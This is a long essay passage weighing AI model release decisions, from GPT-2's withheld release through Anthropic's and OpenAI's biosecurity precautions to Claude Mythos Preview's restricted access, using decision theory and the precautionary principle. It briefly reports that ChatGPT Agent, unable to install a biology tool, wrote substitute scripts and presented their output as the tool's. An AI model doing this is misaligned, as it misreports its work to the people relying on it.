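The online magazine The Gradient published arguments on both sides. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Zhang therefore recommended publicizing deceptive technologies rather than keeping them secret, with at most a short delay and a fixed release date. The argument fits fake news better than spam or harassment, which can do damage even when every reader knows a machine wrote the messages.

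Eric Zelikman replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that his main fear was astroturfing, the faking of widespread public support for a cause. Fake comments to the US telecoms regulator in favor of ending net neutrality had been recognizable because their wording was almost identical, and GPT-2 could have written each one differently. But Zelikman conceded that a copy would probably be online within a few months, and that the governments and corporations with most to gain from the model could build their own. The remaining reasons for withholding it were that doing so gave lawmakers some time and started an argument about publication while the stakes were still fairly low.

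Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was undecided, though he is another writer often counted among the defenders. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he compared sudden publication with a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a software flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. He also estimated the cost of a copy. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters of its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so a copy would need about 80 processors for a month, at roughly $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Howard concluded that withholding would give people at least a couple of months to prepare. It would not stop a foreign government, but it would stop many of the people who might build defenses.

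That estimate held up well. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two researchers at Brown University had published their version. Another replicator, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish his model in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. In his *Addendum*, he admitted that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. OpenAI's decision therefore kept comparable models from the public for about six months. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted one of the Brown researchers, Vanya Cohen, who argued that withholding had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication, because the best tools for detecting a model's text were models of the same kind.

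### The dispute of 2025

In its March 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI traced its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to its old expectation of a sudden jump to human-level AI, for which it could only practice. As Mowshowitz quoted the passage, this view led to treating current systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", and OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2. In the version now on its website, OpenAI writes of "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" and says that it "initially" didn't release the model. The company apparently softened the passage after publishing it.

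Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company on X of rewriting history. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's present philosophy of iterative deployment, since the company had published the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) quotes him asking, "What's the evidence this caution was 'disproportionate' ex ante?" Ex ante here means judged by what people knew beforehand. Brundage accepted that "Ex post, it prob. would have been OK" to release everything at once, but denied that this would have been responsible given the information at the time.

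Brundage's larger worry was about future decisions. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had a similar impression. He thought the company was preparing justifications for actions that might not meet its earlier safety standards, and that it had not shown its new standards were better.

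The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of what happened. When asked which part of the decision rested on expecting a sudden jump, he answered "None of it", and in its February announcement OpenAI gave ordinary reasons such as spam and fake news. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, has since recalled that the staff looked at GPT-2 and saw the successors they could build just by making it bigger, which is a prediction of continuous progress. But OpenAI also treated the decision as practice for more powerful systems. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Brundage's account also slightly oversimplifies events, because OpenAI withheld the model in February without a schedule and adopted staged release only in May.

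Mowshowitz sides with Brundage, arguing that the 2019 concerns look silly only in hindsight and that iterative deployment is meant to test such concerns while the developer can still turn the system off. But OpenAI could not turn GPT-2 off after release, because it had published the weights of each version and could not recall them. It could only decide whether to publish the next larger version.

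### What a harmless outcome can prove

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result, a problem called outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants to rate decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Participants rated the decision more favorably when told that the man had lived than when told that he had died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. The participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but they let the outcomes affect their own.

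Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with an account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers how the war had ended and asked how likely they would have thought that result without being told. They gave it a higher probability than readers who did not know the ending.

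Both biases can distort the GPT-2 case. Informed people disagreed at the time about how dangerous the model was. Howard, who knew the technology well, wrote "I'm sure it will be used maliciously", and Zelikman expected serious damage to online discussion, while Hugh Zhang thought that none of the published samples were good enough for direct misuse. Someone with hindsight bias believes that any competent person could see in February 2019 that the model was harmless. Someone with outcome bias may remember the disagreement and still fault OpenAI because nothing happened. The same bias would have protected OpenAI if it had published everything on the first day, because few people would have asked whether it had been reckless.

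The more likely withholding GPT-2 was to prevent harm, the less the absence of harm during that period counts as evidence that the model was safe. Suppose that in February there was a 20% chance that GPT-2 was dangerous, in the sense that immediate release would have caused visible harm within nine months. If withholding was certain to prevent that harm, the estimate should still be 20% after nine months without any. If withholding had only a 50% chance of preventing it, the estimate falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%. If withholding could not have prevented it at all, because attackers already had equivalent models, the estimate falls to zero. A critic therefore can't easily argue both that withholding was useless and that the lack of harm proves nothing. A defender who credits withholding with preventing harm has to stop using the lack of harm as evidence about the model.

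The period after November 2019 is much better evidence, because by then anyone could download the full model. No disaster followed, so GPT-2 was very probably not dangerous to the world of late 2019, and Brundage accepts this. That still doesn't settle whether the February decision was sound, just as whether the patient in the experiment lived or died didn't affect how wise it was to perform the bypass operation.

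### Right about the danger, wrong about the date

Clark (2024), one of the people who made the case for the decision, reviewed it in *Import AI 375* and found that all four predicted misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. Their effect so far had been smaller than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade web content to earn money, was not among the four.

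Clark traces the mistake about timing to OpenAI's having asked what an evil version of itself would do with the technology. Very few organizations had comparable skill, and misuse spread only after products such as ChatGPT made the technology simple enough for anybody to use. Solaiman and colleagues partly foresaw this in 2019, warning that an easy interface could enable unskilled attackers and that nobody could say when such an interface would appear.

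The argument for withholding can fail because of timing even when the danger is real. In the condition for waiting, *p* × *a* × *H* > *C*, the term *a* depends on timing, because a delay averts harm only if the harm would have come during the delay or if people use the time to prepare for it. Fake text at scale became a practical problem years after November 2019, so the nine-month delay averted very little of it directly. OpenAI may have been roughly right about *p* and overestimated *H*, but its largest error was probably in *a*.

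Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 provoked other groups to build and publish similar models, and that releasing it outright would have led to fewer replications. This objection is hard to test and weaker than it sounds, because after an open release everyone would have had the original and nobody would have needed a replica. Withholding the model may still have spread the skill of building such models, and training costs were falling anyway. By Clark's rough figures, GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and about $250 five years later.

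Clark also criticized OpenAI for naming misuses without doing enough experiments to support each one, a criticism that doesn't depend on hindsight. OpenAI warned of impersonation, for example, but presented no experiment on it. EFF had made much the same complaint in February 2019, and Howard had published the low cost of replication one day after the announcement. An answer to Brundage's question about evidence *ex ante* should start with these points and leave out the harmless outcome. They suggest that OpenAI had a weak case for expecting harm and for expecting the delay to prevent it. But the delay was a minor restriction, since it lasted a few months and a small model was available from the start. That made the February decision defensible, though a longer delay would have needed much better evidence.

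### When "reasonable at the time" is no excuse

A developer could defend any false alarm by saying that it acted on what it knew. The defense needs at least two limits.

OpenAI should be judged by what it could easily have found out as well as by what it knew. A doctor who skips a cheap blood test can't be excused for not knowing the result. The Cornell team's first study needed only a news article, a small set of GPT-2's continuations and some readers, so OpenAI could have arranged something similar before its announcement. It would then have had a figure to publish beside its warning about fake news. But nobody could easily have found out in February 2019 how foreign intelligence services would use the model, and it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not knowing that.

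The excuse also weakens as evidence comes in. Between February and November, OpenAI learned that the amateurs most likely to misuse GPT-2 lacked the skill to do so and that other groups could copy the model. If a company had withheld a similar model in 2020 because of another list of imagined misuses, its decision would have been much harder to defend, because it would have ignored what OpenAI had learned. A single false alarm can be an honest mistake, but the developer's method is probably bad if it keeps raising false alarms on the same kind of evidence.

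### Scoring a record of warnings

Outsiders have to judge many warnings together to tell whether a developer's method is bad or it was just unlucky. Forecasters do this by checking calibration, which means checking whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If a well-calibrated developer gives 20 separate warnings of a 10% danger, the danger should fail to materialize in about 18 cases.

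A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If 2 of 20 models turn out to be dangerous, four hypothetical developers would score as follows.

| What the developer said | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% for every model | 0.34 |
| 0% for every model | 0.10 |
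| 10% for every model | 0.09 |
| 50% for four models, including both dangerous ones, and 0% for the rest | 0.05 |

The alarmist scores worst by a wide margin. The developer that said 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it barely beats the one that never warned, because its warnings do not help anyone tell the models apart. The developer that concentrated its warnings on a few models scores best, even though half of those warnings were false alarms.

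OpenAI's February list is impossible to score for accuracy because it gave no probabilities or dates. The statement that "we can imagine" someone using a model for phishing is true whatever happens next. Some outsiders made more specific predictions. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, and Zelikman expected one online within a few months. The Brown University version appeared after six months, which is roughly consistent with both predictions.

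Warnings about withheld models are also hard to score, because a forecast of what would happen after release cannot be tested if the developer never releases the model. A developer can avoid much of this problem by forecasting events that can be checked whether or not it releases the model. It could estimate the chance that a rival will publish an equally capable model within six months, or that a planned study will find that readers cannot tell when the model wrote a text. If a rival does publish such a model, everyone can also see whether the predicted harm follows.

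Even with good records, low-probability warnings take a long time to check. If a perfectly calibrated developer gives ten warnings of a 10% danger, there is a 35% chance that none of them come true. That chance falls below 5% only after 29 such warnings, or after five if the developer puts each danger at 50%. GPT-2 is a single case, and OpenAI gave no probability, so the harmless outcome is almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's later warnings deserve belief.

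### What false alarms cost

Listeners rarely wait for 29 cases. A policymaker might not know whether a developer is careful, in which case 30% of its warnings are right, or warns about everything, in which case 5% are. If the policymaker starts with even odds, one false alarm lowers the estimated chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 42%. Five in a row lower it to 18%, and the policymaker may reasonably ignore the sixth warning. If that warning turns out to be right, the estimate rises to 57%, but only after the harm has happened.

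In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates for tornado warnings between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected death toll was 12% to 29% higher, other conditions being equal. People hear tornado warnings much more often than warnings about AI models, so these figures can't be applied to AI, but they show that a false alarm can harm the public as well as whoever raised it.

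The harm from withholding a model also depends on how widely the alarm spreads. OpenAI could have withheld the same weights for the same nine months while publishing a technical paper and a release schedule and giving security researchers early access. It gave reporters early access, and the headlines left out the doubts in its announcement.

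## Acting when the probability is unknown: precaution and the burden of proof

OpenAI did not assign a probability to any of the misuses it feared from GPT-2, and it would have struggled to defend one. Developers faced the same difficulty over a far worse harm in 2025, when they had to decide whether their newest models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Without a defensible estimate of *p*, a developer cannot tell whether *p* × *a* × *H* exceeds *C*.

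Regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. Many disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites such cases as part of the motivation for the precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry".

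### Weak and strong precaution

In its weak form, the precautionary principle only removes an excuse for doing nothing. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* starts from a version that ministers at a UN commission for Europe adopted in Bergen in 1990, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against it. The strong form treats the lack of certainty as itself a reason to act, and requires serious measures to prevent serious harm whenever we can't rule it out.

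A developer can use the weak form to answer a critic who says "You haven't proved that the model is dangerous, so publish it." But to argue "We can't rule out harm, so we won't publish it", the developer needs the strong form, which is much more controversial. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle. He thinks that no reasonable person could object to the weakest of them and that the strong ones give no guidance.

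### When to choose the least bad worst case

The strong form resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, releasing the model yields 6 units of benefit whether or not it is dangerous, and a dangerous model also does 100 units of harm. The worst outcome is therefore −94 if the model is released and 0 if it never is, so maximin favors never releasing it. The result is the same if the chance of danger is one in a billion, or if the benefit is 90 units instead of 6.

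Few people would accept that as a general rule. The political philosopher John Rawls set conditions for using maximin, and Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, adopts them to define a core version of the precautionary principle:

- The people deciding have no probabilities, or good reason to doubt the ones they have.
- They care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum.
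- Some of the outcomes they face are unacceptable.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets all three. Nobody knows the probability of an abrupt change in the climate, some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, and stabilizing emissions would cost about 2% of world production by estimates at the time. Gardiner adds that many critics who think they are refuting the principle are really arguing that a particular case doesn't meet the conditions. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to a later statement of this view, argues that precaution consists of many different practices, such as those used in navigation, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. That may be right about precaution in general, but the three conditions are still a useful test for a model release.

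Developers usually know something about the probability of misuse, even though their estimates are unreliable. Suppose that competent experts put the chance of danger somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. Releasing the model now is then worth 5.9 units at the lowest estimate and 1 at the highest, while waiting to learn the truth is worth 3 and 2.85. A developer who acts on the least favorable estimate should wait, since 2.85 is more than 1. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes this attitude, called ambiguity aversion, as one of two ways to ground worst-case reasoning in decision theory. The other is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when people know the probabilities.

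Ambiguity aversion is milder than maximin because evidence can change the decision it recommends. If better tests brought the highest defensible estimate down from 5% to 3%, the same cautious developer should release at once, but maximin would still forbid release. A developer who can defend a range of estimates, even a wide one, therefore doesn't need maximin.

The condition about gains is harder to meet. The guaranteed minimum is what people can already do with the models on the market. If a new model is only slightly better than those, its users lose little when the developer withholds it, but it probably adds little danger either. A model far ahead of the others may be much more dangerous, but its users also have much more to gain from it. So the condition tends to fail for the models that developers have most reason to fear. A developer can avoid this problem by withholding only some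 of a model's capabilities. Very few people need help growing dangerous viruses, so nearly everyone loses nothing when a filter blocks those answers.

Whether the worst outcome is unacceptable depends on the kind of harm. An engineered pandemic clearly qualifies, the spam and fake reviews that OpenAI feared in 2019 clearly don't, and cyberattacks fall in between. A compliance definition in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview counts more than 50 deaths in a single incident, or $1 billion of damage, as a catastrophic risk. Societies regularly accept some chance of losses on that scale, for instance by building on flood plains. So a harm can meet a company's definition of catastrophic without being so bad that its probability stops mattering.

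### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection is that a strong precautionary principle is paralyzing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A model that could help a terrorist grow a virus might also help a laboratory design a vaccine. If the developer can't rule out that releasing the model will lead to a pandemic, it also can't rule out that withholding it will leave the world without a vaccine during one, so the principle forbids both. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore most of what is at stake.

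Read replies that this misunderstands precaution. Somebody who stays at home forever to avoid being run over isn't being careful, because lack of exercise is dangerous too. We have to ask which choice is most cautious on balance. This answer is sensible, but it is a large concession, because judging what is cautious "on balance" requires comparing risks, which the principle was meant to replace. Read partly accepts this but denies that people can make most of their decisions by calculation.

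In a more precise reply, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it doesn't also forbid it under the same standard of evidence. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

If a developer withholds a model because somebody can describe how it might lead to a disaster, the reasoning fails the consistency test, since somebody can also describe how withholding it might lead to one. The developer has to raise the standard of evidence, perhaps by requiring tests in which the model gets people past a step that has defeated earlier attempts. Release may still look dangerous by that standard, while withholding looks safe unless a vaccine team can show that it depends on the model. Precaution then no longer rules out both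 options, but "we can't rule it out" is no longer enough to justify withholding. To meet the efficiency requirement, the developer must also explain why a filter or a list of vetted users wouldn't be enough.

### Keeping out merely imaginable harms

Defenders of the principle also need a way to exclude fanciful harms. It is logically possible that a chatbot will one day write a sentence that drives every reader to murder, and no test could rule this out. Hopster finds that scholars of the principle seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against a realistic possibility. Read similarly requires a real possibility of harm, not a merely logical one.

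A harm from a model counts as a realistic possibility only if it has at least a mechanism whose steps people can examine. Someone must want to do the harm, such people must usually fail at some step, and there must be some evidence that the model helps with that step. Biological weapons meet this standard fairly well. Anthropic describes the work as requiring much knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and usually held up at one or more bottlenecks, and a tester can check whether a model helps with each bottleneck. The murderous sentence doesn't meet the standard because nobody can name a step by which it would work.

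When people combine the threshold with maximin, a harm just above the threshold determines the decision, while one just below it is ignored, even though the two may be almost equally likely. The decision then depends heavily on where the threshold is set, and nobody has found a principled way to set it. This is another reason to use the threshold only to choose which harms to investigate, and to base the size of the response on what the investigation finds.

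### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic built a burden of proof into its safety policy. The policy set a threshold for dangerous capability, which a model would reach if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Any model that reached the threshold needed stricter protections. Anthropic explained that the same applied to any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so an unclear result was enough to require the stricter protections.

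Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get the stricter protections. In the most direct of Anthropic's tests, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Opus 4 scored 25% on average, and the group with it scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic also tested whether the model could complete long virology tasks by itself.

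| Test | Result that would suggest low risk | Result that would suggest high risk | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet alone | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% |

The planning trial suggested an acceptable risk by Anthropic's own threshold, a ratio of 2.8, and all the participants made critical errors. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger. The groups were so small that the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8, and one virology score was in the high-risk range. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially more risk in certain parts of the process, but also mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. There was clearly some evidence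 of danger, though it was mixed. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, nevertheless questioned how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure the real danger.

Tests were only part of the reason Anthropic activated stricter protections. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to protect its next most advanced model more strictly, even if it had not yet established the need. It wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start improving them. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

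The choice of tests also made this kind of answer likely. Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can show that it is above. Most of the company's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are much harder to run and typically need human participants. Failing a rule-out test does not show that a model is dangerous. As models improve, the result of such testing will increasingly often be "not ruled out".

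Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public anyway. It added separate models that scan users' questions and the answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Vetted organizations could get exemptions. The company also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are a large file, these limits make them hard to steal unnoticed. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

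### ChatGPT Agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied this label to ChatGPT Agent while stating in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

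OpenAI instead gave a cumulative argument. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and although each improvement since then looked minor alone, OpenAI believed that enough of them would take a model past it. This is a reasonable worry, because a company that only compares each model with the last one could cross any threshold without noticing. But the argument doesn't identify which model crosses the threshold, and would have applied almost as well to the model before or after.

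The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the difference. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent failed just as o3 did. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

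Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that would answer anything. They thought it could significantly help users, especially graduate students with laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the agent's mistakes could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These experts were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

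OpenAI had no controlled trial to compare with these opinions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven leading developers that July, listed such a trial only for Anthropic. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice, but thought it "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. These included refusing suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review. OpenAI released the agent to the public with the safeguards in place, and used almost the same wording about precaution for GPT-5.

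Both companies acted on "we cannot rule it out," but they withheld only some answers. In the running example, suppose a filter gives up 0.1 units of benefit and averts half of the 100 units of harm. The filter is worth having if the chance of danger is above 0.2%. Never releasing the model gives up all 6 units of benefit, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 6%. That threshold is thirty times higher, so a chance of danger that amply justifies the filter may be far too small to justify withholding the model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence, and that praise seems deserved when the response is a filter. It would be a mistake to cite the two cases as precedents for withholding a model on the same evidence.

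### A trial in a real laboratory

Written plans and quiz answers are weak evidence of whether somebody can keep cells alive in a dish. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical laboratory work directly. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their only training was in safety, plus four hours on how to use a language model. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

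The three core tasks together model how someone makes a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants with AI did somewhat better in other respects. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

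The models did poorly on DNA assembly, frequently suggesting wrong sequences and materials. Yet SecureBio had found that ChatGPT Agent could design DNA fragments for a standard assembly method almost perfectly. Hong and colleagues don't list the agent among their models, so the difference may partly reflect a better system. It probably also reflects the user's expertise, since a specialist knows what to request and can spot a bad answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

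The trial bears quite directly on Opus 4, which participants could use without the filters that Anthropic had added for the public. The result is evidence that the model did not turn many novices into competent virologists, but it is less conclusive than the headline suggests because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. The trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and if there were no effect, it would produce a null result about 95% of the time. Learning only that the trial found no significant difference should therefore lower this person's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the alternative were a tripling,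 its probability should fall from 50% to about 22%. A large effect therefore looks unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

The result does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to add safeguards. The trial began a month after Anthropic released Opus 4, and its results appeared the following February, so what informed people expected in 2025 is a better guide to what was reasonable then. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the share of participants who completed the core tasks, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. The companies' caution was in line with this expert opinion, although the experts appear to have been too pessimistic about the danger. People who use similar forecasts to defend stricter measures against future models should take account of this error.

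Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and a determined attacker might use the tools better and have more than eight weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview nearly matched leading experts at designing biological sequences and could save even experts substantial time. A null result for mid-2025 models is weak evidence about a model like that. It does show that a model can score high on biology tests and still give beginners very little practical help, and nobody should assume without a new trial that this gap has closed.

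### Who has to prove what

Developers could not satisfy a rule requiring them to prove a model safe, because no existing test can prove that. Brundage feared that OpenAI was adopting the opposite rule, under which somebody must prove a model dangerous before the developer takes precautions. Outsiders could rarely provide that proof, because they have neither the unreleased model nor a version without safeguards, and the clearest proof would be harm that had already happened.

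Who should produce the evidence and how much evidence is enough are separate questions. The developer should produce it, since it has the model, can pay for the tests and profits from a release. How much is enough should depend on how burdensome the measure is, just as police need less evidence to search a house than a court needs to imprison its owner. A realistic mechanism for harm and an inconclusive test are enough to justify a narrow filter. To withhold a whole model, a developer should have positive evidence that the model gets people past a real obstacle to causing harm, and reasons to think that a filter or restricted access would fail.

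A private company does not have to give a reason for not selling its product. But a company that tells the public its model is too dangerous to release is making a factual claim that governments and competitors may act on. It should support that claim as well as it would have to support a claim that the model was safe.

"We cannot rule it out" is a weak reason to withhold a model if no test result could count against it. Read argues that the case for precaution grows stronger as the future becomes more uncertain. Applied to AI developers, this would give a company that ran no tests the best case for withholding. A claim that no result could weaken also makes testing pointless. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and says that a reassuring trial would leave this figure unchanged. Then the company can't consistently raise it after an alarming trial either,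 because the estimate before a trial has to equal the average of the possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is.

Claims about protection can also be impossible to disprove. *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI's standard for security controls on High models as so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

Anthropic did better than most by publishing its 2.8 line and saying that it might lift the protections, but neither step produced a clear answer. The planning trial's result fell below the line, and Anthropic applied the protections anyway. In February 2026, it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could not make a strong argument either that the risk from a model was low or that it was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available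 by the time they arrived. Two months later, the company still found it hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold it had applied to Opus 4. It had also moved away from "rule-in" and "rule-out" towards an overall judgment of risk after safeguards. This approach better reflects what tests can settle, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed points to check.

The unresolved doubt did little harm here because people could use Opus 4 throughout. If Anthropic had withheld the model until it could rule out the danger, the public might have waited nearly a year without getting any closer to a release. A developer that wants to withhold a model should therefore announce, before testing, which result would lead it to release the model. For example, it could commit to releasing the model unless novices who use it complete a set of laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices who don't.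 The trial should include enough people to detect such a difference. Since such trials take months, the developer should also say which quicker tests it will rely on if the results come too late.

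## Was the danger real? The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had written working attacks on widely used software in the company's own tests. Anthropic therefore had experimental evidence of the ability it feared, which OpenAI lacked with GPT-2 in 2019. Later tests by outsiders support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, but leave it unclear how much better it was than earlier models at finding them.

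### From internal use to Project Glasswing

Anthropic saw early in training that the model would probably be very capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February. In the tests that followed, according to Anthropic, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help.

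Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access to about 150 more organizations.

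Anthropic argued that the same skills can be used to repair software or attack it, and that other developers would soon have models with these skills, so defenders needed a head start. It also had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous answers. It planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model first, and aimed to eventually give all its users access to "Mythos-class" models. The delay was therefore meant to end once the safeguards were good enough, but Anthropic set no date and named no test that outsiders could use to judge them.

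Some independent observers accepted this reasoning at once. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary" to him.

### What "too dangerous to release" left out

Reporters soon reduced Anthropic's position to a slogan. A photo caption in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reads "Anthropic initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". Schenck (2026) used a similar phrase in the Android Authority article *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*.

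The system card makes a narrower claim. In a footnote, Anthropic said that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules under which it had added protections to Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. The company also concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low.

The system card's conclusion is about catastrophic harm, a term the policy reserves for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. It covers four sources of such harm: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' wishes, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks by users are not on the list. A wave of cyberattacks on hospitals and small firms could do great damage without being catastrophic in this sense, so a critic would be wrong to read the conclusion as an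 admission that Anthropic had invented the danger.

Anthropic estimated that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year. If a general release had raised that cost by 1% for six months, the extra harm would have been $2.5 billion. A rise of 0.01% would have added $25 million, probably less than the public lost by going without the model. Anthropic published no estimate of the increase it expected, writing only that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

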